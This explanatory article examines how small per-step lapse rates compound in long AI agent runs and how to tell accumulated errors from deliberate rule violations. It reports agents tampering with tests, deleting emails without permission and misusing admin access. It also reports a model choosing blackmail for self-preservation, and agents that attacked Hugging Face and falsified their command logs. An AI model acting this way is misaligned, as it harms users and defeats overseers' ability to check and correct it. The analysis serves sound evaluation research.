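# How small per-step lapses add up in long AI agent runs, and whether they explain agent misbehavior

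## How a small chance per step becomes a large chance per run

An AI agent connects a language model to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hundreds of actions, until it reports that the task is done or runs out of time. Agents make mistakes, and they also sometimes break rules, for instance by deleting files they had no permission to delete or by tampering with the tests that grade their work. One explanation for both is that if each action has a tiny chance of going wrong, a long enough run will probably contain at least one that does. The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how well it describes real agents, and the evidence for it is much stronger for ordinary mistakes than for broken rules.

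### Agents, steps and runs

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass and tells it not to change the tests. The agent runs the tests and reads the error message. It opens the file the message points to, edits a function and runs the tests again. A different test fails, so the agent edits a second function, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports back. Each cycle of reasoning, acting and seeing the result is a step. The whole attempt is a run, which here has seven steps. Many papers use "episode" or "trajectory" instead of "run". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "episode" and distinguishes the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that executes commands, stores memory and retries what failed.

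A lapse is any step that goes wrong, whatever the cause. Some lapses are errors, or failures of competence, such as editing the wrong function. Others are violations, in which the agent does something the programmer ruled out, such as rewriting a failing test so that it passes.

Real runs are often much longer than seven steps. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues published logs of their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers, and a session can hold several requests from the user. Not counting steps that answer a user's message directly, the median session had 15 steps, one in ten had 135 or more, and one in a hundred had 1,107 or more. Single requests were shorter, and one in a hundred took 86 steps or more. These developers were researchers who build computer systems, so other people's sessions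 may well look different. Benchmark runs can reach similar lengths. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests coding agents in sessions where the user keeps sending feedback and corrections, one of the longest runs took over 1,000 steps and 27 user messages.

### The product formula

Write p for the per-step rate, the chance that a given step contains a lapse, and n for the number of steps. The simplest assumption is that p is the same at every step and that each step's outcome is independent of the others. Call this the constant-rate model. The chance that one step is clean is 1 − p. The chance that two steps are both clean is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The per-run rate, meaning the share of runs with at least one lapse, is whatever remains:

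per-run rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the per-run rate, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is close to 1 − e^(−pn), because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. This approximation depends only on pn, the average number of lapses in a run. While pn is well below one, the per-run rate is roughly pn, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the risk. The per-run rate is 63% at pn = 1 and 95% at pn = 3.

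| Per-step rate | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 1.0% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 18% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will more likely than not make at least one error over 1,000 steps. If the error rate is 1% per step, the chance of at least one error passes one half at step 69. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the general rule that, for a per-step error rate p, this halfway point comes after about 0.69/p steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or about 700 steps at an error rate of 0.1%. Researchers who study how long a software task agents can finish call the same quantity the "half-life".

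The formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. This length grows faster and faster as accuracy per step approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten, though scores on a benchmark of short tasks would barely change.

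The risk of a lapse varies widely across the session lengths that Zhu and colleagues recorded. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a lapse, a session of the median length, 15 steps, has a 1.5% chance of containing at least one. The chance rises to 13% at 135 steps and 67% at 1,107 steps. The average session is about five times as long as the median one, so the shorter half of the sessions holds at most about a tenth of all the steps. Most of the steps, and under this model most of the lapses, are in sessions that a small random sample would probably miss. Someone who checked a handful of typical sessions would therefore probably conclude that the agent never lapses.

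### Working backwards from a target

Suppose a company wants violations in no more than 1% of its 500-step runs. If p is the chance of a violation at each step, setting 1 − (1 − p)^500 equal to 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.00201%, or about one violation in 50,000 steps. An agent that broke a rule once in 10,000 steps would do so in about 5% of runs, roughly five times the target.

Showing that an agent meets such a standard is hard, because a tester may run it for a long time and see no violation even though the risk is not zero. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death or complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains to them how large the risk could still be. If n cases include no bad event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided n is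 above 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces this "rule of three" to statistical papers from 1981 and 1983 and calls it very accurate for large n.

The rule follows from the product formula. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean steps in a row is about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. So if p were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n steps would occur less than 5% of the time.

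Under this rule, the company's target requires 3 divided by 0.00002, or about 150,000 steps without a violation, which is 300 full-length runs. Counting by steps instead of runs doesn't reduce the testing needed, since 300 clean runs also put the upper limit for the per-run rate at 3/300, or 1%. Zhu and colleagues put the average price of a step at $0.11 at the providers' list prices, so the model calls would cost roughly $16,500. A person or another program must then inspect every step well enough to be sure that it was clean. A single violation in the sample raises the requirement to about 236,000 steps. A target of one bad run in 10,000, which is reasonable for an agent with access to a company's payments, would require 15 million clean steps, at a cost of about $1.65 million.

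Tests with short runs can make an agent seem safer in long runs than it is. Suppose a developer tries an agent on 1,000 separate tasks of 20 steps each and finds no violation in the 20,000 steps. The upper limit on the violation rate is then 0.015% per step, so as many as 7% of 500-step runs could still contain a violation.

Winkler and colleagues state the rule of three for independent trials, but steps within one run may not be independent. Three hundred attempts at the same task are weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 300 different tasks, even with the same number of steps. If a violation depends on a particular feature of a task, such as a test that no honest code could pass, repeating a task without that feature will never reveal the violation. In that case, the 150,000 steps are closer to a minimum than an estimate.

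### Longer runs, unchanged conduct

An agent might commit a violation on 0.05% of its steps, or one in 2,000. If people give it jobs of about 20 steps in its first months, 1% of runs will contain a violation. If they later trust it with jobs of 500 steps, the share will rise to 22%. A chart of violations per run would show misbehavior growing more than twentyfold, even though the agent's violation rate per step had not changed.

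The average number of violations for a given amount of work hasn't changed either. Ten thousand steps will contain five violations on average, however they are divided into runs. If they are split into 500 short runs, about five runs, or 1%, will contain a violation. If they are split into 20 long runs, two violations will sometimes fall in the same run, so on average between four and five runs, or about 22%, will contain at least one. The percentage rises because the number of runs with a violation barely changes while the total number of runs falls from 500 to 20.

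Longer runs can also hide real progress. Suppose a new model halves the per-step lapse rate to 0.025%, and users respond by giving it tasks 25 times as long. The per-run rate then rises from 1% to 12%, even though the model has improved.

A rising per-run rate matters even if the per-step rate has not changed. A person whose files an agent has deleted suffers the same loss even if the agent is no more destructive per step than last year's, and if long runs come with wider permissions, each violation may also do more damage. However, a per-run rate is hard to interpret without the number of steps. A rise from 1% to 22% is consistent with an unchanged per-step rate if runs have become 25 times as long, but if they have only doubled in length, the agent has become much worse per step.

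*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent actually takes, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs are therefore long partly because something went wrong in them. If long runs contain more lapses than short ones, some of the difference may come from hard tasks and struggling agents rather than from length itself. Comparing tasks by the number of steps a competent worker would need avoids part of this problem, but few logs record that number.

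### Errors and violations

The success of an ordinary task depends on the state in which the run ends. If the coding agent edits the wrong function at step 3 and a test fails at step 4, the agent can still put the function back. This is called recovery: the agent notices and undoes an error, so the run still succeeds. Even imperfect recovery greatly reduces the failure rate. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps and repairs 95% of its errors before the run ends. Then only 0.05% of steps leave a lasting fault. Over 500 steps, 99% of runs contain an error, but only 22% fail.

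Miranda proposes a model in which the agent moves between two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance that the agent slips off track at any step, and r the chance that an agent off track gets back on at the next step. In a long run, the chance that the agent is off track settles at e/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 20%, that is just under 5%, whether the run has lasted 100 steps or 10,000. Success then hardly depends on the length of the run, even though the agent slips many times along the way. Miranda offers the model as an alternative to the product formula, to test against records of how success falls with length, since we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which is right.

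There is no such levelling off for irreversible violations, because no later step can remove them from the record. Wang and colleagues contrast a badly formed command, which may be only a passing error, with the unauthorized disclosure of information, which they class as a safety failure regardless of the final answer. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent can usually retry a missed task requirement or make up for it elsewhere, but crossing a safety limit may do irreversible damage. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to check before deleting any email. The agent complies at first. Many harmless exchanges later, the user tells it to resume the job, and it starts deleting emails without asking. Those emails stay lost even if it finishes the clean-up perfectly.

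Wang and colleagues describe a case from a published set of runs in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rolling the agent's memory back to an earlier point would let it try the task again but would not restore the account's old name, because the name is stored in a system outside the agent.

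In that run the agent took 98 actions, and only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything in the outside world. Almost any step can contain an error, but a violation needs an opportunity, which is a step where that particular breach is possible and would help the agent finish its task. A step spent reading documentation, for example, gives the agent no opportunity to delete someone's email. If a run contains ten opportunities and the agent has a 1% chance of taking each one, the chance of at least one violation is 9.6%, whether the run has 500 steps or 1,000. A longer run raises the risk of a violation only to the extent that it contains more opportunities, so using the total number of steps as n can greatly exaggerate the effect of length.

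The line between errors and violations is not always clear. An agent that carelessly pays an invoice twice has made an error it may be unable to undo. An agent might also rewrite a test it was forbidden to change, then restore it three steps later with no harm done. A user who cares only about the finished code would probably let that pass, but an auditor would still record a violation. The per-run rate of violations therefore depends partly on whether the person counting looks at the agent's actions or the final result.

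### Where the argument comes from

The product rule predates language models. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, connect it with the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. By postwar accounts, the first ten missiles all failed despite great care over the quality of their parts, and the mathematician Robert Lusser, brought in as a consultant, worked out why. If a machine needs all its components to work, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a machine with 500 parts that each work 99.9% of the time works 61% of the time. Engineers call this Lusser's law. Errors can grow faster in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the program learns only from situations the expert got into, so one mistake can put it somewhere unfamiliar,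 where it makes more. If it errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, that means up to ten mistakes instead of 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that growth returns to roughly Tε if the program trains on the situations its own choices lead to and if mistakes there are quick to repair. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument famous by applying it to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He reasoned that if each token has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he called the problem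 "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides of September 2025, where he also stated the condition "assuming independence of errors". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls independence "a very strong assumption".

### How much rests on independence

Generated text gives reason to doubt that errors compound this simply. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that an error rate of 1% per token would leave only 37% of 100-token passages correct, yet current models write coherent text over many pages and routinely correct themselves partway. The paper's explanation is that a small fraction of tokens determines most of the long-range structure, so errors matter in only a few places. In the agent logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median step contains 214 tokens of output. If even 0.1% of tokens were fatally wrong, about a fifth of such steps would fail, and almost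 no session of ordinary length would finish without a failed step. Per-token error rates are therefore a poor guide to per-step error rates.

The formula applies to steps under the same three conditions that Miranda lists for tokens: a constant rate, independence, and no recovery. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed the evidence on long tasks, call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that shows what the records would look like if nothing beyond independent compounding were going on. Agents already show signs of departing from it. Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rise during a run, partly because a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, is one form of carry-over, in which an earlier lapse raises the chance of later ones in the same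 run.

Whether lapses are independent has the largest effect on the per-run rate. Suppose an agent lapses on 0.1% of its steps and each run has 500 steps. If the lapses are independent, 39% of runs contain at least one. If no run contains more than one, the figure is 50%, the maximum possible. If lapses come in bursts of five, it is about 10%. If every step in a few runs is a lapse and no other run has any, it is 0.1%. The average per-step rate is the same in all four cases, but the highest per-run rate is 500 times the lowest.

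Shen and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require outcomes to be independent. They count opportunities for a violation instead of steps, and they use the hazard, which is the chance of a violation at a given opportunity when none has happened yet. Suppose the hazard is always at least ε, whatever the agent has done and seen so far. The chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is then a product of n factors, each at most 1 − ε, so the per-run rate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% and each run has 500 opportunities, at least 39% of runs contain a violation.

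The result is sound, but it depends on the floor, meaning the lower limit on the hazard at each opportunity. An average lapse rate does not establish that limit. In the burst example, lapses make up 0.1% of steps, but the hazard in a run that is still clean is only 0.02%, because most lapses follow other lapses. A hazard that stays above zero is not enough either. If it is one in four at the first opportunity and halves each time after that, the chance of ever seeing a violation never rises above about 42%. Shen and colleagues therefore require the lower limits on the hazard to add up to infinity before they conclude that a violation is eventually certain.

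A floor may also be missing simply because the agent misbehaves only in certain situations. For example, an agent might rewrite the tests whenever it cannot pass them honestly, and never otherwise. Over a mixture of tasks it will show some average rate of violations, which one could put into the product formula. But on a task it can solve, its hazard is zero at every step, even in a run of 5,000 steps.

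## How to tell accumulated lapses from a single decision

Suppose a coding agent must make a failing test pass without changing any tests, but it changes one in 40% of its 500-step runs. That rate could arise in at least three ways.

If the violations are *independent chances*, the agent has the same small risk of editing a test at every step, perhaps because it confuses two files. By the product formula, a risk of about 0.1% per step is enough to account for them. With *carry-over*, an early error causes the later violations. The agent might misread its instructions at step 20 as banning only the deletion of tests, write that into its plan, and edit tests at steps 200 and 310 because the plan allows it. In a *single decision*, the agent reaches a test that no legitimate code can pass and rewrites it, and it would usually do the same if restarted from that point.

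### What happens when runs get longer

Doubling the length of the runs distinguishes the simplest versions of these explanations. If the chances of a violation at each step are independent, 60% of runs finish the first 500 steps without one, and 60% of those finish the next 500 without one, so 64% of all runs contain a violation by step 1,000. If the violation comes from a dilemma present in 40% of the tasks, and longer tasks are no more likely to contain it, the rate stays at 40%. Carry-over can give a rate in between. Suppose half of all runs pick up the misreading near the start, and 80% of those lead to an edited test by step 500. If the remaining misled runs follow at the same rate, about 96% of the misled runs, or 48% of all runs, will contain a violation by step 1,000.

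A flat rate does not prove a dilemma, however, because runs also end for other reasons. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models a run as ending when one of three things happens: the agent finishes the task, stops safely, or does something with an effect outside its permitted scope. If at each step the agent has a 1% chance of a violation and a 1.5% chance of finishing, nearly every run ends well before step 500, and 40% of runs end in a violation. Raising the step limit from 500 to 1,000 would then barely change the rate, even though every violation was an accident. The comparison therefore needs longer tasks as well as a higher limit.

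The first half of a long task may be harder than the same work set as a short task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Each 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The effect appeared again on new chains and in a second model. A follow-up on Qwen3-8B found that most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt and very little from the request for more steps. The study measured errors, not violations, but if longer tasks also make violations more likely at every step, the per-run rate will rise faster than the product formula predicts, even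 if no earlier lapse caused a later one.

### Opportunity and uptake

Even a perfect curve of violations against length would leave the main question open. A violation needs an opportunity, so the per-step rate is a product:

per-step rate = chance that a step offers an opportunity × chance that the agent takes it

The second factor is uptake, the share of opportunities the agent takes. A violation rate of 0.1% per step may mean that 10% of steps offer an opportunity and an erratic agent takes 1% of them, or that only 0.1% of steps offer one and a consistent agent always takes it. Over 500 steps, the erratic agent meets about 50 opportunities and passes up nearly all of them, while the consistent agent meets none in most runs. Yet if opportunities occur at random, both agents commit at least one violation in 39% of 500-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs, and their percentages match at every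 other run length too.

A violation rate that rises with run length therefore doesn't show that the agent behaves randomly when it has an opportunity to break the rule. A task with exactly one opportunity distinguishes the two agents, because the erratic one breaks the rule in 1% of runs and the consistent one in all of them.

Bouke similarly separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its scope from the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Counting only completed violations would give a rate of 12%, although the model tried in 92% of runs. Few published records allow this correction. Only 11 of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited clearly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and the incident reports don't include the number of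 attempts that failed before one worked. The separation also doesn't neatly divide blame between agent and environment, because what an agent attempts depends on the tools it sees and on whether earlier attempts failed.

### Evidence from inside the runs

Six kinds of evidence can help where length cannot:

| Test | Independent chances | Carry-over | Single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart just before the violation | Rarely recurs at that step | Usually recurs, but less often from before the early lapse | Usually recurs |
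| Remove one opportunity | Rate barely falls | Another violation takes its place | Rate falls sharply |
| Timing of the first violation | Anywhere in the run | Some time after an earlier lapse | When the opportunity arises |
| Violations per run | Rarely more than a few | Several after the first | One, or several serving one plan |
| Repeated runs of one task | Results vary | Results depend on the early steps | Results mostly agree |
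| Written reasoning | Rule absent or misapplied | Relies on an earlier mistake | May name the rule and go ahead |

Restarting is the most direct of these tests. The tester saves the run just before the violation and lets the agent continue from there 100 times. The erratic agent repeats the violation at that step about once, and the consistent agent repeats it every time. Carry-over also produces many repeats, so the tester has to restart from an earlier step to distinguish it from consistent behavior. The misled coding agent will edit a test in most restarts from step 190, but in only about 40% of restarts from step 10, before the misreading, which is the same rate as in fresh runs.

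The result depends heavily on the restart point. If the saved text already includes the agent's conclusion that it will edit the test, almost every restart will repeat the violation, whatever led to it. A restart also doesn't fully recreate the original situation if an outside system has changed, as with the renamed chat account. Many results will fall in the middle. If an agent repeats a violation in 30 of 100 restarts, the 30% rate is more informative than the label "accumulated lapses" or "single decision".

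In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a staged scenario where a model can blackmail an employee over an affair. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models, cut them at every sentence, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A tester who relies on handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that nothing would have changed the decision.

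Repeating a task from the beginning is simpler but less precise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran each task at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which does not. The share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but the share was also larger in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate. This supports chance as an explanation for errors in long runs. It is weaker evidence about violations, because the agentic part of the study scored code by the tests it passed. An agent that breaks a rule half the time when it faces a dilemma would also show high variance, even though a single decision determines the outcome of each run.

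### Taking the opportunity away

Removing one suspected opportunity for a violation and leaving the others is more informative than making the violation impossible everywhere, which brings its rate to zero under any explanation. If the erratic agent has 50 opportunities in a run, removing one lowers the share of its runs with a violation from 39.5% to 38.9%. If a single dilemma accounts for all the violations, removing it ends them. Removing one test would not stop the misled coding agent, because it would edit another.

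*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a human and stop. This suggests that cheating was a choice that depended on the available alternatives. However, the new option came with instructions for using it, and their wording may explain some of the drop. On another set of tasks, a stricter prompt alone cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

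The same experiments also roughly test whether longer runs lead to more cheating. Letting agents submit their work up to ten times raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%, whereas ten independent 33% chances would have raised it to 98%. Agents don't always use all ten submissions, and averaging models that cheat often with models that rarely do makes the rise smaller. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain if each submission carries an independent chance of cheating.

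An agent can also lose the rule itself during a long run. When the record of the run grows too long for the model to read, the surrounding software often replaces it with a summary, which may leave the rule out. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated office and technical tasks that could always be finished without breaking a rule. When a forbidden action was available and the summary had dropped the rule against it, 55% of runs contained a violation. Bouke reports a rate of 9% when the rule was still in view. In ten further kinds of work, restoring the rule cut the rate from 62% to zero. Summaries that kept the rule did no harm.

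If longer runs need more summaries, violations may rise with length because a summary left out the rule and the agent no longer sees it. This is a form of carry-over, but the software that wrote the summary made the early lapse. If a tester restarted the run from points after the summary, the agent would break the rule repeatedly, and the tester could easily mistake that for a settled decision to ignore it.

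### Timing, clusters and hard tasks

In the 40% example, independent chances would spread the first violations across the whole run, with half occurring by about step 218. Single decisions should instead come at recognizable moments, such as after several failed attempts or at a step whose result nobody can check. If those moments are scattered at random, the timing will look the same in both cases.

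The method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that could claim a reward too early, estimating the hazard of a first claim at each of 20 steps. Runs that reach step 20 without a claim are "censored", meaning it is unknown whether they would have made one later. Assuming that they never would have would understate the risk.

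A long gap between cause and effect is natural evidence of carry-over. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs to their origins and found that the typical fault entered 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. But they looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, which favors early origins. They also examined only failed runs, so we can't tell how often successful runs contained similar faults.

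If violations occurred independently of one another, 31% of runs would have exactly one and 9% would have two or more. A much larger share with two or more would suggest carry-over between steps. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a single decision can take 30 steps to carry out, and an auditor might count each step as a violation.

Differences in task difficulty can also look like carry-over from one lapse to the next. Suppose half of an agent's runs are on hard tasks, with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, and half are on easy tasks, with a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that no lapse affects any other. Of the runs that lapse in the first 100 steps, 56% lapse again in the next 100, compared with 25% of the runs with no lapse in the first 100. The risk is higher after an early lapse only because runs with early lapses are more likely to be on hard tasks.

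The same mixture makes agents appear to grow more reliable as they work. The average hazard is 0.55% at the first step but 0.16% among runs still clean after 300 steps, because most runs on hard tasks are no longer clean by then. Toby Ord first proposed a constant hazard for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard falls during a task. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same kind of falling hazard curve. Some of these curves are also consistent with a hazard that rises within every task.

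Running the same task several times helps remove this illusion. Among repeated runs of one hard task, those that lapsed early should be no more likely to lapse later unless the lapses really are connected. Even two runs per task help with the 40% example. Both runs will contain a violation in 16% of tasks if every task carries the same independent risk, but in 40% of tasks if that share contains a dilemma that always leads the agent to commit a violation.

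Zhao cites a count of this kind for software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of a task by the same agent either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes of the runs were independent. Much of that agreement may be because some tasks were far too easy or too hard for the agent.

The intraclass correlation measures this agreement from 0 to 1, as the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks. If every run has the same independent risk of a violation, the correlation is 0. If violations come only from a dilemma that appears in 40% of tasks and always leads to one, it is 1. But if the dilemma appears in 80% of tasks and the agent gives in half the time, it is only 0.17, so a low value doesn't rule out single decisions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues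 (2025) ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The values ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. Stable estimates took 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. The data for this test are often missing because benchmark designers who want only an average score get more from spending the same money on more tasks with fewer repeats.

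A high correlation shows that tasks differ, but not why. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that each request to a model has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few requests often account for most of this risk, but many small probabilities can also add up. Telling a dilemma from a task that is merely long or difficult requires looking at what the risky tasks have in common. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises set up an unauthorized message board. Bouke calculates that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that some model had solved. This suggests that impossible tasks were the trigger, but it doesn't show how often any one agent would have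 made the same choice again.

### What "deliberate" can mean

A list of commands rarely shows whether an agent broke a rule deliberately. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may leave the same log whether it confused two names or chose to remove a folder it had no permission to touch. In practice, "deliberate" can mean two things that someone can check. The agent may mention the rule in its written reasoning and break it anyway, which suggests that it took the rule into account. Or it may break the rule in most restarts, which shows that the violation was not a fluke. Either can occur without the other. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents consistently broke rules that the summary had left out, so they had no rule to mention in their reasoning. An erratic agent might mention the rule and override it in only one restart out of 100.

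Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a model acted. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues removed such statements and let the model continue, the statements soon stopped reappearing and the outcome hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect on the outcome. The stated motive therefore seems to have been more a justification for the action than a cause of it.

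A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. A choice that looks like one decision in a run's log may therefore be the result of many small nudges within a single step.

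Sometimes even the record of actions is false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that used the message board, many of which later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, which meets the first test of "deliberate". But agents had found a way to make the log show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale.

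## Software tasks of growing length and the half-life of agents

METR has measured how often agents finish software tasks that take people anywhere from a second to many hours. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person could explain the results, much as in the product formula. Later analyses show that success rates alone are weak evidence of what happens inside a run.

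### Measuring tasks in human time

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared very different tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing benchmarks and 66 new short tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Each model then attempted each task about eight times (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*), and METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time.

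The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half. An agent with a horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent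 models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is this wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. The human times are also uncertain. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

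### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord argues that agents fail more often on longer tasks because the risk of failure accumulates. A two-hour task is often just one hour of work followed by another. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour, and the second is equally risky, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

In general, let T be the agent's 50% horizon and t the time a person needs for the task. If the chance of failure is the same for every human-minute of work, then

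chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Each further T minutes of work halves the chance that the agent has not yet failed, however long it has already been working. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives t = T × log₂(1/p). For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the half-life. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the half-life, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours (one working week) would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

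METR publishes 80% horizons, so we can check this prediction. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's figures for the later OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
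| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

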